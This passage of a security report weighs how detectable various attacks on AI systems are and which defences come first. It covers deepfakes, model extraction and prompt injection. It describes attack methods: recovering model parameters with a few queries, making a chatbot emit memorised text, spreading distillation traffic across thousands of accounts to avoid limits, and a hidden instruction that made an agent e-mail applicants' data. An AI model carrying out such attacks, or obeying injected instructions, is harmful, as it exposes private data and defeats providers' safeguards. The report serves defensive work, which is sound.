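The often-quoted falls in AUC are 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The detailed results match the audio and image figures but imply a fall of only about 41% for video. That is still severe, because a detector whose AUC drops from 0.95 to 0.51 has lost almost all its ability to tell real from fake.

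When fakes are rare, most of the commercial detectors' alerts are false alarms. If a company screens 1,000 voice recordings and one is fake, the best audio detector produces about 75 alerts, about 1% of them correct. For 1,000 images with one fake, the image detector would produce about 12 alerts, about 6% of them correct. The same tools are more useful in a newsroom that checks only suspicious clips, because a much larger share of those clips are fake.

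#### What the test flatters and what it makes harder

People often submitted a clip because they couldn't judge it themselves, so the material was harder than average. Detectors may do better on crude fakes that nobody bothered to submit.

The audio results probably overstate how well commercial detectors perform. When the researchers could not trace a clip to a reliable source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of manipulation and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Some of the labels used to score the detectors therefore depended partly on the same kind of product. The scores also leave out files that a detector could not process, for example because it found no face, although a user would still need an answer about them.

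Chandra and colleagues estimate that human forensic analysts reach at least 90% accuracy, a level no commercial detector reached. They based this estimate on how rarely two labellers disagreed, but two people can agree and both be wrong. Unlike detectors that examine only the file, the analysts also searched for the original footage, read fact-checkers' reports and excluded files they couldn't settle. Their results show that looking beyond the file helps, and don't contradict the poor results for people who only watch or listen.

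#### Why detectors fail

Outdated training data explains much of the failure. After Chandra and colleagues trained the open-source detectors on 60% of the new material, the best audio detector's AUC on the remaining 40% rose from 0.58 to 0.92, and the best video detector's rose from 0.63 to 0.82. The training and test material all came from 2024, so these results don't show how the retrained detectors would handle the next year's generators. A buyer should ask how often the vendor retrains the product as well as how accurate it is.

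Some weaknesses remained after retraining. Background music lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18 percentage points and raised the share of fakes they missed by 26 points. A fraudster can exploit this without technical knowledge by playing a song in the background. Detectors also had trouble with videos in which only some faces were fake and videos with changes outside the face.

The commercial tests date from December 2024, and both generators and detectors have changed since. No 2026 edition of the benchmark seems to exist. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a July paper about a new detection system, reviews other tests with similar results. On Chameleon, a set of images that had deceived people, the accuracy of leading detectors fell towards chance. In a benchmark from the identity-checking company Sumsub, most open-source detectors failed after simple changes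 to image quality. Commercial tools audited on political deepfakes also performed worse in real conditions than in the laboratory.

### Recorded files and live calls

An analyst can take time over a recorded file, running several detectors, comparing the clip with longer footage and asking the person shown whether the event took place. An answer the next day may still limit the spread of a fake political speech, but in a payment fraud the money has usually gone by then.

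A detector has only seconds to judge a live call, and every alert interrupts a conversation that is nearly always genuine. The figures in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* come from recorded files, so they do not measure performance under these conditions. No published test seems to give both detection and false-alarm rates for ordinary business calls, so a table should not present a vendor's result on clean recordings as a rate for live calls.

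On a live call, unlike with a file, the person who answers can ask the caller to do something unexpected. Govind Mittal and colleagues tested this method, called challenge and response, on real-time face swaps. They used eight challenges that force the software to draw something unusual, such as a face partly covered by a hand. Human judges separated real from fake with an AUC of about 0.89, and an automatic scorer reached 0.80. The work began in 2022, and its results are not a reliable measure of current performance because newer software may cope with the same challenges. The method also helps only if the employee thinks to challenge a caller who, as in the Arup fraud, appears to be the boss.

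### What missing provenance data shows

Provenance data records where a genuine file came from, so there is no need to search for traces of fakery. Under Content Credentials, an open standard that Adobe, Microsoft and Google support, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed a file. Anyone can check the signature and see whether the file has changed since.

A missing record is usually very weak evidence that a file is fake. Many cameras never create one, and a screenshot or an upload to a social network can remove it. For example, if 2% of genuine files of some kind carry a record and no fakes do, a missing record raises the chance that a file is fake from 10% to only about 10.2%.

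A missing signature is strong evidence of a fake when the source almost always signs its files. If a news agency signs 99% of its photographs, an initial 10% suspicion that an unsigned photograph under its name is fake rises to about 92%. A company could apply this to its own recorded announcements if it signs them consistently and recipients know to check.

Even a valid record can confirm only that a certain camera took a photograph, and the camera may have been pointed at a screen showing a deepfake. Some AI companies add watermarks to their generators' output. Finding one is good evidence that the company's tool made or altered the file, but a file without one may still be fake, because other tools add no watermark. Ordinary telephone calls carry neither kind of evidence about the voice.

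### Three forms of extraction

Extraction can produce a copy of a model's behaviour, some of its parameters, or information about its training data. The experiments below all date from before 2025. They show what is possible and roughly how many queries it takes, but not whether the same attacks work on current services.

#### Training a copy

A copy trained on a model's answers can have a different design and different weights from the original. In 2019, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues copied a model that answers questions about a passage of text. They sent it about 88,000 queries, which they estimated would cost $115. Their copy scored 86 out of 100 on a standard test, compared with 91 for the original.

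Their questions were random words drawn from Wikipedia passages, which a provider could recognise as nonsense. An attacker today who wants to copy a chatbot's programming skill sends real programming tasks, which look like a paying customer's work.

#### Recovering parameters

Parameter recovery aims at the numbers inside the model. For a simple model it is ordinary algebra. Take one that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability p:

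ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker knows the inputs x₁ and x₂ and sees p, so each query gives one equation. Setting both inputs to zero reveals b. Setting x₁ to one and x₂ to zero reveals w₁ + b, and swapping the two values reveals w₂ + b. Three queries therefore recover all three parameters if the service reports exact probabilities.

In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this approach to recover a model hosted by Amazon that recognised handwritten digits. It took 650 queries and about 70 seconds. Large models have far too many layers to recover with such simple algebra, but in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's older language models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in queries. That layer is a small part of each model and would not let anyone run a copy. OpenAI then restricted the features that the attack relied on.

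#### Recovering training data

A language model sometimes repeats passages memorised during training. In a 2021 study, Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They picked 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were, including some that contained names and contact details. Two years later, a team led by Milad Nasr asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually began to produce other text, and about $200 worth of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages.

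Model inversion reconstructs something typical of the training data without needing a memorised copy. In a 2015 experiment by Matt Fredrikson and colleagues, the attacker knew a person's name and had access to a face-recognition model. The attacker's program started with a blank image and repeatedly adjusted it to increase the model's confidence that the image showed that person. Skilled workers could use the resulting image to pick the person out of a line-up up to 95% of the time. The method works best when each category covers one person, because an image typical of "cat" reveals nothing about any particular cat.

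In membership inference, an attacker submits a record to a model and uses the model's confidence to guess whether the record was in its training data. This works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. In 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues tried it on a model of shoppers' purchases that they had trained with a Google service. They guessed correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. After preparing on models of their own, attackers need only one query per record. The attack works much less well on LLMs. In most tests in a 2024 study by Michael Duan and colleagues, such attacks were barely better than guessing. A correct guess matters only if membership is itself sensitive, for example because all the records belong to patients with one disease.

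### How Anthropic and Google found distillation campaigns

The best current evidence on detection concerns attempts to copy models by distillation. A single request rarely reveals a campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt, which any business might send, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

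Anthropic linked the accounts in the campaigns it disclosed in February through their internet addresses, payment methods, timing and request metadata. It says the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. It compared the timing of the traffic it attributes to MiniMax with the company's public product plans. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release, which would be odd for thousands of unrelated customers.

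Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But by Anthropic's count, the campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges, so detection could limit the harm but not prevent it.

Some campaigns include identifiable text in each request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an operation by Alibaba that added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. A provider that knows such an instruction can search for it. But attackers also adapt. Another lab tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

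Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a smaller case, in which attackers sent more than 100,000 prompts telling Gemini to keep its internal reasoning in the user's language. They were apparently trying to copy its reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning, but it doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how the attack was detected.

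### How ordinary one account can look

A limit on each account would miss much of this traffic, as the average number of exchanges per account shows. The Alibaba figures for April to June come from a letter to two US senators, which Music Business Worldwide reported in *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. The other counts come from Anthropic's February and September reports. All the figures are approximate.

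| Campaign, as Anthropic describes it | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 667 | Period not given |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,152 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 | 857 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 6 |
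| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | 2,823 | 282 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 | 13 |

Six requests a day is light use for one person. Even 857 a day, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, is plausible for a business that has built Claude into its software. But these are averages, and traffic is unlikely to be spread evenly. The total number of accounts also includes any that the provider banned and the attacker replaced, so the accounts active on a particular day may have been busier than the averages suggest.

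According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded questions from customers of its Kimi model to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. No filter could recognise such a question as an attack from its wording, because an ordinary user had asked it for an ordinary reason.

Providers therefore have to examine groups of accounts, which creates false alarms. Unrelated customers may share an internet address through a reseller, or use the same popular prompt from a public coding tool. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports an October update in which Anthropic says its classifiers may block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million harmless requests. The update also says that Anthropic's safeguards left distillers with 90% to 99% less data.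 This figure covers only known distillers and is not a detection rate, because nobody can count the campaigns that Anthropic missed.

Anthropic's counts of the Alibaba campaign suggest how much a provider can miss or fail to stop. In its June letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, but in its September report it counted more than 151 million from May to July. If both counts are complete, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, or more than two million a day. Either the campaign grew after Anthropic had identified it, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

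### Why small leaks escape

Counting queries is a good way to detect large-scale copying because a useful copy of a general model needs answers on many subjects. An attacker can spread ten million queries over more accounts, but each new account needs an identity, a payment method and an internet connection, and reusing any of these helps the provider link the accounts. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page about one of its countermeasures, says that new accounts have the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. Checking new accounts may therefore find more campaigns than spreading the same effort over all customers.

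An attacker may need very few queries to extract training data. If a provider investigates groups that send more than 100,000 similar requests, an attacker who needs 200 to recover one customer's details reaches only 0.2% of the limit. Membership inference can take a single query, which no count could distinguish from normal use. Lowering the limit enough to catch these attacks would flag almost every customer.

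For memorised text, the owner can instead use a program to compare each answer with the training data and flag long exact matches. Like the output filter that Deep and colleagues tested against leaked system prompts, this would miss a paraphrase or an encoded copy. It would also flag harmless matches, such as a famous poem or a standard software licence. It does not detect membership inference, which uses the model's confidence and can work even when the answer contains no training text.

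Counting also fails when the copier never queries the model. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of ordinary users' conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through third-party applications. A provider might find the intermediary, but it could not detect the buyer from the buyer's own traffic.

The owner can also examine a rival's finished model for signs of copying, such as the same rare mistakes. This comes too late to prevent the copying. Similar mistakes are also weak evidence on their own, because text written by popular models is now common on the web and ends up in other companies' training data.

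### The companies' claims and the replies

All the campaign figures are the companies' own claims, which outsiders cannot check without the account logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells the model in question and asked Congress to penalise Chinese labs for distillation. According to EconoTimes, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations on 8 September, naming six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. This gives the claims some support, but it is unclear how far the agencies relied on the AI companies' own evidence.

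China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", EconoTimes reports. None of the three firms accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by 25 June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

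Chen and Zhang quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who says that distillation is a common industry technique and that the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate but objects to fraudulent accounts and copying without permission, which Tian's point about the technique does not address. His claim about motive is a fair reason to want independent evidence.

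A detection rating depends more on the counts of exchanges and accounts than on which company ran which campaign. Anthropic can also measure those counts more directly than it can establish who was behind the campaigns.

### Rating the two attacks

The ratings use the same scale as before. For deepfakes, the defender is an employee on the call or someone examining a file. For extraction, it is the company that runs the model and can see its accounts and logs.

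| Attack | Detection difficulty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake on a live call, judged by the employee | Hard | Moderate |
| Deepfake on a live call, judged by an automatic detector | Not established | None |
| Recorded deepfake, judged by an automatic detector alone | Moderate to hard | Moderate |
| Recorded deepfake, judged by an analyst who can look for the original | Moderate | Moderate |
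| Large-scale copying through many accounts | Moderate | Low |
| Copying from bought transcripts | Hard | Moderate |
| Recovery of parameters | Not established | None |
| Recovery of memorised text, with a check on the answers | Moderate | Low |
| Model inversion or membership inference | Hard | Low |

Detecting a deepfake by having an analyst check the recording is rated "moderate" instead of "easy" because the check often comes after the harm. Detecting large-scale copying of a model is also rated "moderate" because Anthropic found several campaigns, but only after millions of exchanges. A smaller provider without Anthropic's staff or contacts at other AI companies would probably find this copying harder to detect.

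In a table with one rating per attack, deepfakes should be rated "hard" to detect, because the costly frauds against companies tend to depend on a live conversation or an urgent message. Extraction should be rated "moderate to hard", though this average covers more variation than most. A company worried about a rival copying its model can monitor query volume, while one worried about attackers extracting patients' records has to assume that its monitoring will miss the attack.

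## Choosing the first defence against each attack

None of the six attack types is rated "easy" to detect overall, and three of them (poisoning, deepfakes and adversarial inputs) are rated "hard". A defence that depends on detection fails whenever the detector misses the attack. This suggests that where detection is unreliable, the first defence should be one that works even if the attack goes unnoticed.

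Prevention and containment can both work without recognising an attack. Prevention keeps the attack out, for example by accepting training data only from known sources. Containment limits what a system can do or reach. An input filter, however, has to recognise an attack before it can block it.

Measures that don't look for attacks apply to everyone, so they get in the way of ordinary work. They may also give no warning of an attack. For example, a company whose agent cannot send files outside may never learn that someone keeps trying to make it do so. Detection is therefore still a good second step.

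| Attack | First-line defence | Why it works on an unnoticed attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Limit tools, permissions and output destinations | The agent obeys but can do little harm | Moderate, from benchmarks |
| Poisoning | Accept data only from controlled, recorded sources | The attacker cannot add data | Low |
| Supply-chain attack | Pin versions and verify signatures | A swapped file fails the check | High for altered files, low for the rest |
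| Deepfake | Confirm payments and credential resets through a known channel | Nobody has to judge the voice | Low, from cases |
| Extraction of a model | Verified accounts with query limits | Copying becomes slower and dearer | Low |
| Extraction of training data | Keep sensitive data out of training | The model has nothing to reveal | High |
| Adversarial input | Add an independent check before consequential decisions | One wrong answer is not enough | Low to moderate |

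### Prompt injection: limit what the agent can do

In its 2026 list, OWASP advises designers to assume that an injection will eventually get past the model, Infosecurity Magazine reports. They should then restrict what the model may do and where its output may go. Invicti quotes OWASP as telling designers to stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of its technical directors, compares the attack with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form. Developers can prevent SQL injection completely, but he doubts that the same will ever be true of prompt injection. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can.

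David C also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges drop to that person's. This requires more than limiting whom an e-mail agent can write to. Suppose the agent may send messages only to people who have already written to the company. An attacker who has written in is then an allowed recipient, so an injected instruction could still make the agent reply with the customer list. Under the rule, the agent can open only public documents while it handles a stranger's message, so it can't read the customer list or send it.

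The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot sent data out through the web address of an image rather than a message, so a limit on e-mail recipients would not have stopped it. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists three of Google's rule-based controls: cleaning web addresses, asking the user to confirm actions, and restricting which tools an agent may use one after another. Google can change these controls through a settings file, which is faster than retraining a detector.

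Removing a permission may take minutes, but the agent loses whatever it used the permission for. An agent that cannot read the calendar while handling outside mail cannot suggest a meeting time. Requiring human approval instead restores the function but takes up the user's attention. If an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds, the user spends 20 minutes a day on them and may stop reading them carefully.

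### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting:

1. A "privileged" model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
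2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them as untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address with its label, and the privileged model never sees it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy. This is a short function that checks where the values came from and who may read them, then allows or denies the call.

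A message in the channel that instructs the agent to delete files has no effect, because the program contains no such step. The message could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and only a policy can stop that. But a policy that rejects every address from an untrusted source would also block the genuine message to Bob, unless the user approves it.

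*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others, using 949 attacked tasks for each model and configuration. The paper's extension of CaMeL also protects the messages between agents.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
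| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that beat CaMeL all worked because one agent copied outside text into its instructions to another agent, which then treated the text as trusted. In a separate demonstration, an instruction hidden in a database of job applicants made the last agent in the chain e-mail the applicants' details to an outsider. The extension prevents such attacks by passing outside text through a second channel, which the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read.

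On another benchmark with 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extension lowered the rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two.

CaMeL therefore looks hard to justify for those two models. Without it, attacks succeeded in less than 1% of their tasks on average, so it could reduce attacks only slightly. But the benchmark uses fixed attacks, and adaptive attacks have broken many defences that did well against fixed ones. CaMeL's protection of the program does not depend on how an attacker words the injection, so its advantage should be larger against an attacker who keeps trying new wordings. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results do not measure how well it stops a swapped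 address.

#### How much usefulness is lost

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite losses of up to 30% in completed tasks for CaMeL and similar designs. They consider the usual comparison unfair because it counts a task as failed if the protected agent would have needed human approval, but lets the unprotected agent do anything without asking. Many companies already require human approval for an agent's important actions.

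A basic version of such a design reduced user approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without completing fewer tasks, because the system asked only about actions that it could not show to be safe. Kolluri and colleagues reduced approvals further by letting the user approve a source instead of each action. If an e-mail contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the e-mail once and the agent does all ten. However, a user who overlooks one injected line in that e-mail also approves the attack.

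A plan fixed in advance also fails when circumstances change. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a missing software component, which can stop an agent that is not allowed to revise its plan. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, the most popular benchmark, require such a revision, so tests on it probably understate how often fixed plans fail in less predictable work. The paper proposes allowing revisions, but the model that approves them would receive only structured summaries, never raw outside text.

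CaMeL can also waste work because it checks each action only when the agent is about to take it. An agent may work for an hour before a policy blocks the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce this waste by checking the whole program against the policies before it runs.

A company can follow OWASP's advice without CaMeL, and should start by removing unnecessary tools, which is simpler. CaMeL suits an agent that needs both private data and powerful tools, does fairly predictable work, and could do serious damage.

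### Where authorities disagree about filtering

OWASP and the NCSC both put containment before filtering. David C warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Google combines fixed controls, trained detectors and a hardened model, but Gavish does not say which should come first or give attack success rates for any of them. OpenAI also describes several layers of safeguards and calls prompt injection an open challenge.

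Part of this difference comes from what each organisation controls. Google and OpenAI can retrain their models, and any improvement reaches all their customers. A company that rents a model cannot retrain it in the same way, but it can decide which tools its agent has.

Some evidence favours special training of the model over controls placed around it. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, only the training clearly helped. The benchmark also tested a control modelled on CaMeL and another called Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges. Neither clearly reduced attack success, as nine of the ten confidence intervals overlapped with those for unprotected agents. Progent also reduced usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with usefulness data.

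These results apply to the versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted for that benchmark, not to every use of them. The model training that helped is in the same family as MetaSecAlign, which adaptive attacks have beaten 96% of the time. *INFUSE* is therefore a good reason to test a containment measure after installing it, but not a reason to put filtering or model training first.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives another reason to limit an agent's actions. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, using persuasion instead of obvious orders. A filter that checks for orders would miss these attacks, but denying the agent permission to take the action stops both kinds.

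Filtering can still come first for a chatbot with no tools and no private data, because there is little damage to contain. For an agent, a filter is a second layer that takes little effort to add and helps against copied attacks.

### Poisoning: control who can add data

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own examples can reduce the risk of poisoning without having to recognise poisoned examples. It gives only a few named people write access, records the source of each file and who changed it, and stores a hash of the approved version. Before training, a program compares the files with their hashes and rejects any that have changed.

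Having a second person review every example is practical for small datasets. At 30 seconds each, 5,000 examples take about 42 hours. A record of who supplied each example is also useful after an attack. If one supplier turns out to be dishonest, the company can remove everything from that supplier and retrain, without finding each poisoned example.

This does not work for text collected from the whole web, because nobody controls the sources. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and in a 2023 paper, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that the domains behind some of those addresses had expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough of those domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

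Storing a hash beside each address would reveal whether an image had changed since someone compiled the list. It would also reject images that a website had merely resized, so the developer would lose some good data. Provenance does not establish whether data is true or harmless, so a hash cannot help if an image was already poisoned when someone added it to the list.

Tests on held-out data, which the developer keeps out of training, can reveal poisoning that makes the whole model worse, but they rarely reveal a backdoor. Natanzi and Tang list private held-out tests alongside signed datasets and scans for poison. That combination is sensible, but a good test score should not replace control over the data.

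A company that rents its model cannot do any of this. Its first defence, as with prompt injection, is to limit what the model can do, because a backdoor in a model without tools can cause only bad answers.

### Supply chain: fix the version and check the file

A trusted hash or signature reliably detects when someone has altered a genuine file after its release, so the rule permits a detector as the first defence against this kind of supply-chain attack.

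Pinning means naming the exact version of each component, usually with its hash, so that the installer accepts nothing else. A company that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM would not have received the malicious versions in March 2026. Signatures also help verify who published a file. For models, the signature should cover the whole bundle, including scripts and settings, because an attacker can split an attack between files that look harmless on their own.

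Pinned software also misses security fixes until someone updates it, and the new version may be malicious. Waiting a week before installing ordinary updates would have avoided the LiteLLM attack and the fake PyTorch package, but not the xz-utils backdoor or the tampered SolarWinds update, which both went unnoticed for longer. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which an attacker could exploit by disguising malware as an urgent fix.

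For model weights, the best choice is a format that stores only numbers, such as Safetensors. This keeps out hidden code but not a backdoor in the weights. Converting a file is usually quick, but some models need their own code to run, and a buyer has to check that code separately.

An inventory of components shortens the response to an attack, although it does not prevent one. A company that knows which computers have LiteLLM installed, and which versions, can replace the exposed passwords the same day. Without an inventory, a company first has to search every project.

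Most of these tools are free, so the main cost is staff time. Reviewing updates for two hours a week at $50 an hour would cost about $5,000 a year. No study seems to measure how many attacks these measures prevent together. Malicious code in a trusted release passes every check on the file, so the company has to contain the damage instead. It can install and test new components on a machine that holds no important passwords, so there is little for the code to steal.

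### Deepfakes: call back on a known number

The first defence against a fraudster who clones a director's voice is for the employee to hang up and ring the director on the number in the company's records, which the fraudster doesn't control. The real director can then confirm or deny making the request. This works equally well against a perfect clone, a poor one and a human mimic.

The details of the call-back rule matter more than the technology. Staff must take the phone number from an existing record, never from the message or the caller. The rule has to cover changes to bank details and password resets as well as payments, and it has to apply to requests from the chief executive, because fraudsters imitate senior people.

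In the Arup fraud, a call to the chief financial officer's usual number would probably have exposed the deception. But the employee was suspicious at first and then trusted the video call, so a callback rule that staff can skip is a weak defence. A stronger defence is a payment system that blocks large transfers until a second person, who was not on the call, has confirmed them.

In July 2025, the consumer-goods company Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, for about $380 million. Clorox alleged that help-desk staff had given a hacker new passwords without checking the caller's identity. Cognizant disputes its responsibility. The case apparently involved no deepfake, but checking a caller's identity before resetting a password would also protect against one.

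A company that makes 400 ten-minute calls a year to confirm large payments and changed bank details would spend about $3,300 on them at $50 an hour. No published trial seems to measure how much fraud these calls prevent, so the case for them depends on how they work and on incidents like these. They fail if the attacker also controls the known channel, for example after persuading a telephone company to transfer the director's number. For very large sums, confirmation in person or by two separate channels is worth the delay.

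#### Training and provenance standards

Training staff to recognise deepfakes is a weaker first step, since even people with training or technical help judge only about 62% to 65% of items correctly. In a 2025 study of more than 19,000 employees at a Californian hospital system, Grant Ho and colleagues found that training reduced failures on simulated phishing e-mails by less than two percentage points. This is only indirect evidence about deepfakes, because judging an e-mail is a different task from judging a voice. Training is more useful if it teaches staff when to call back, because they can follow that procedure without having to spot a fake.

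Media provenance standards protect published recordings better than private calls. One such standard, C2PA, defines signed records called Content Credentials. Each record holds a hash of the image and details such as the time and device. Editing programs that support the standard can add their own signed entries, so a reader can follow the changes.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the device that makes it. In 2025, Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an image it had not taken. The standard is free to use, but a publisher needs a certificate and software that keeps the record intact at every step.

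For telephone calls, the closest equivalent is STIR/SHAKEN, a system that American carriers use to sign the caller's number, which makes the number harder to fake. It does not examine the voice, and a fraudster calling from their own number can pass the check.

### Extraction: match the measure to the form

No single measure stops every form of extraction:

| Measure | Copying a model's behaviour | Recovering parameters | Recovering training data |
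|---|---|---|---|
| Verified accounts | Makes many accounts dearer | Little effect | Little effect, but helps trace the attacker |
| Query limits | Slow it down | Limited effect, since some attacks need few queries | Little effect |
| Less detailed outputs | Remove some useful information | Block the simplest attacks | Weaken inversion and some membership inference |
| Sensitive data kept out of training | No effect | No effect | Prevents recovery of that data |

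Authentication and query limits together make copying a model more expensive. If a copier needs ten million answers and each account may request 1,000, the copier needs 10,000 accounts. An identity check that raises the price of a usable account from $1 to $30 raises the total from $10,000 to $300,000. That would deter a student but perhaps not a company that expects to save millions in research. The limit also inconveniences large customers, who need a way to apply for a higher one.

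A limit on the number of requests is crude, because one long answer may contain more useful training material than a hundred short ones. According to Invicti, OWASP now recommends token limits and spending caps. OWASP's main concern is the cost of running the model, but a token limit is also a better defence against copying than a request limit.

Less detailed outputs mainly make it harder to recover the model's parameters. In the simple model described earlier, an attacker recovers the parameters from ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the service reports. If p is 0.731, the result is 1.000. If the service rounds p to 0.73, the result is 0.995, so the attacker's copy is almost as good. If the service reports only "yes" or "no", the attacker can't use this equation and has to search for inputs where the answer changes, which takes many more queries. But customers also lose the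 probability, which a bank, for example, might use to decide which loan applications need a human reviewer. Reporting only the answer doesn't block all membership inference either, since Christopher Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in 2021 that some attacks work from the answers alone.

Keeping sensitive data out of training is the strongest measure in the table, because a model cannot repeat a record it never received. If the model needs such data to answer a question, the system can look up the record when the user asks and check whether they may see it. That check protects the record only if the lookup uses the user's own permissions.

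If some personal data has to stay in the training data, removing duplicates makes the model less likely to leak it. In 2022, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that language models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Removing duplicates takes fairly little computation, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular person's data won't leak.

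Differential privacy does give a guarantee. Its basic form requires that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

With a small ε, training would be almost as likely to produce the same model without the record, so the model reveals little about that record. Developers achieve this by limiting how much each example can change the weights and adding random noise, which makes the model less capable. VaultGemma, a language model Google trained this way in 2025, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. That loss of capability is too great for most general chatbots, but it may be acceptable for a small model trained on medical records.

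### Adversarial inputs: add a check that fails differently

A system should check an important answer from a model against another source before acting on it. For example, a car can compare its camera's output with a map and a laser sensor. Suppose an attacker fools the camera system 10% of the time and the second check 10% of the time. If the two fail independently, both fail only 1% of the time, but if the same trick works on both, the combined rate may stay at 10%.

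Using different sensors does not guarantee that they will fail independently. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed objects whose shape hid them from both a camera system and a laser sensor, with success rates above 90% in their tests. A designer therefore has to test whether one change to the scene could affect both sensors.

People are a good second check against small changes to images, because a change that fools a model usually leaves the image looking normal to a person. But at five seconds each, checking 10,000 images a day takes about 14 hours, while checking only the 200 where a mistake would be most serious takes about 17 minutes. The system should choose those 200 by the consequences of a wrong answer, not by the model's confidence, because a model can give an adversarial image a very high confidence score.

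#### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training makes the model itself more resistant. It replaces the usual goal of training, a low loss on genuine examples, with a low loss on the worst version of each example:

minimise over the weights: average of [ max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

At each training step, the developer's program attacks the current model to find a harmful change δ to each image, then adjusts the weights so that the model gets the altered images right. If the attack takes seven rounds, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

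| Test | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Largest change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87% | 46% | 8 of 255 |
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 94% | 74% | 8 of 255 |
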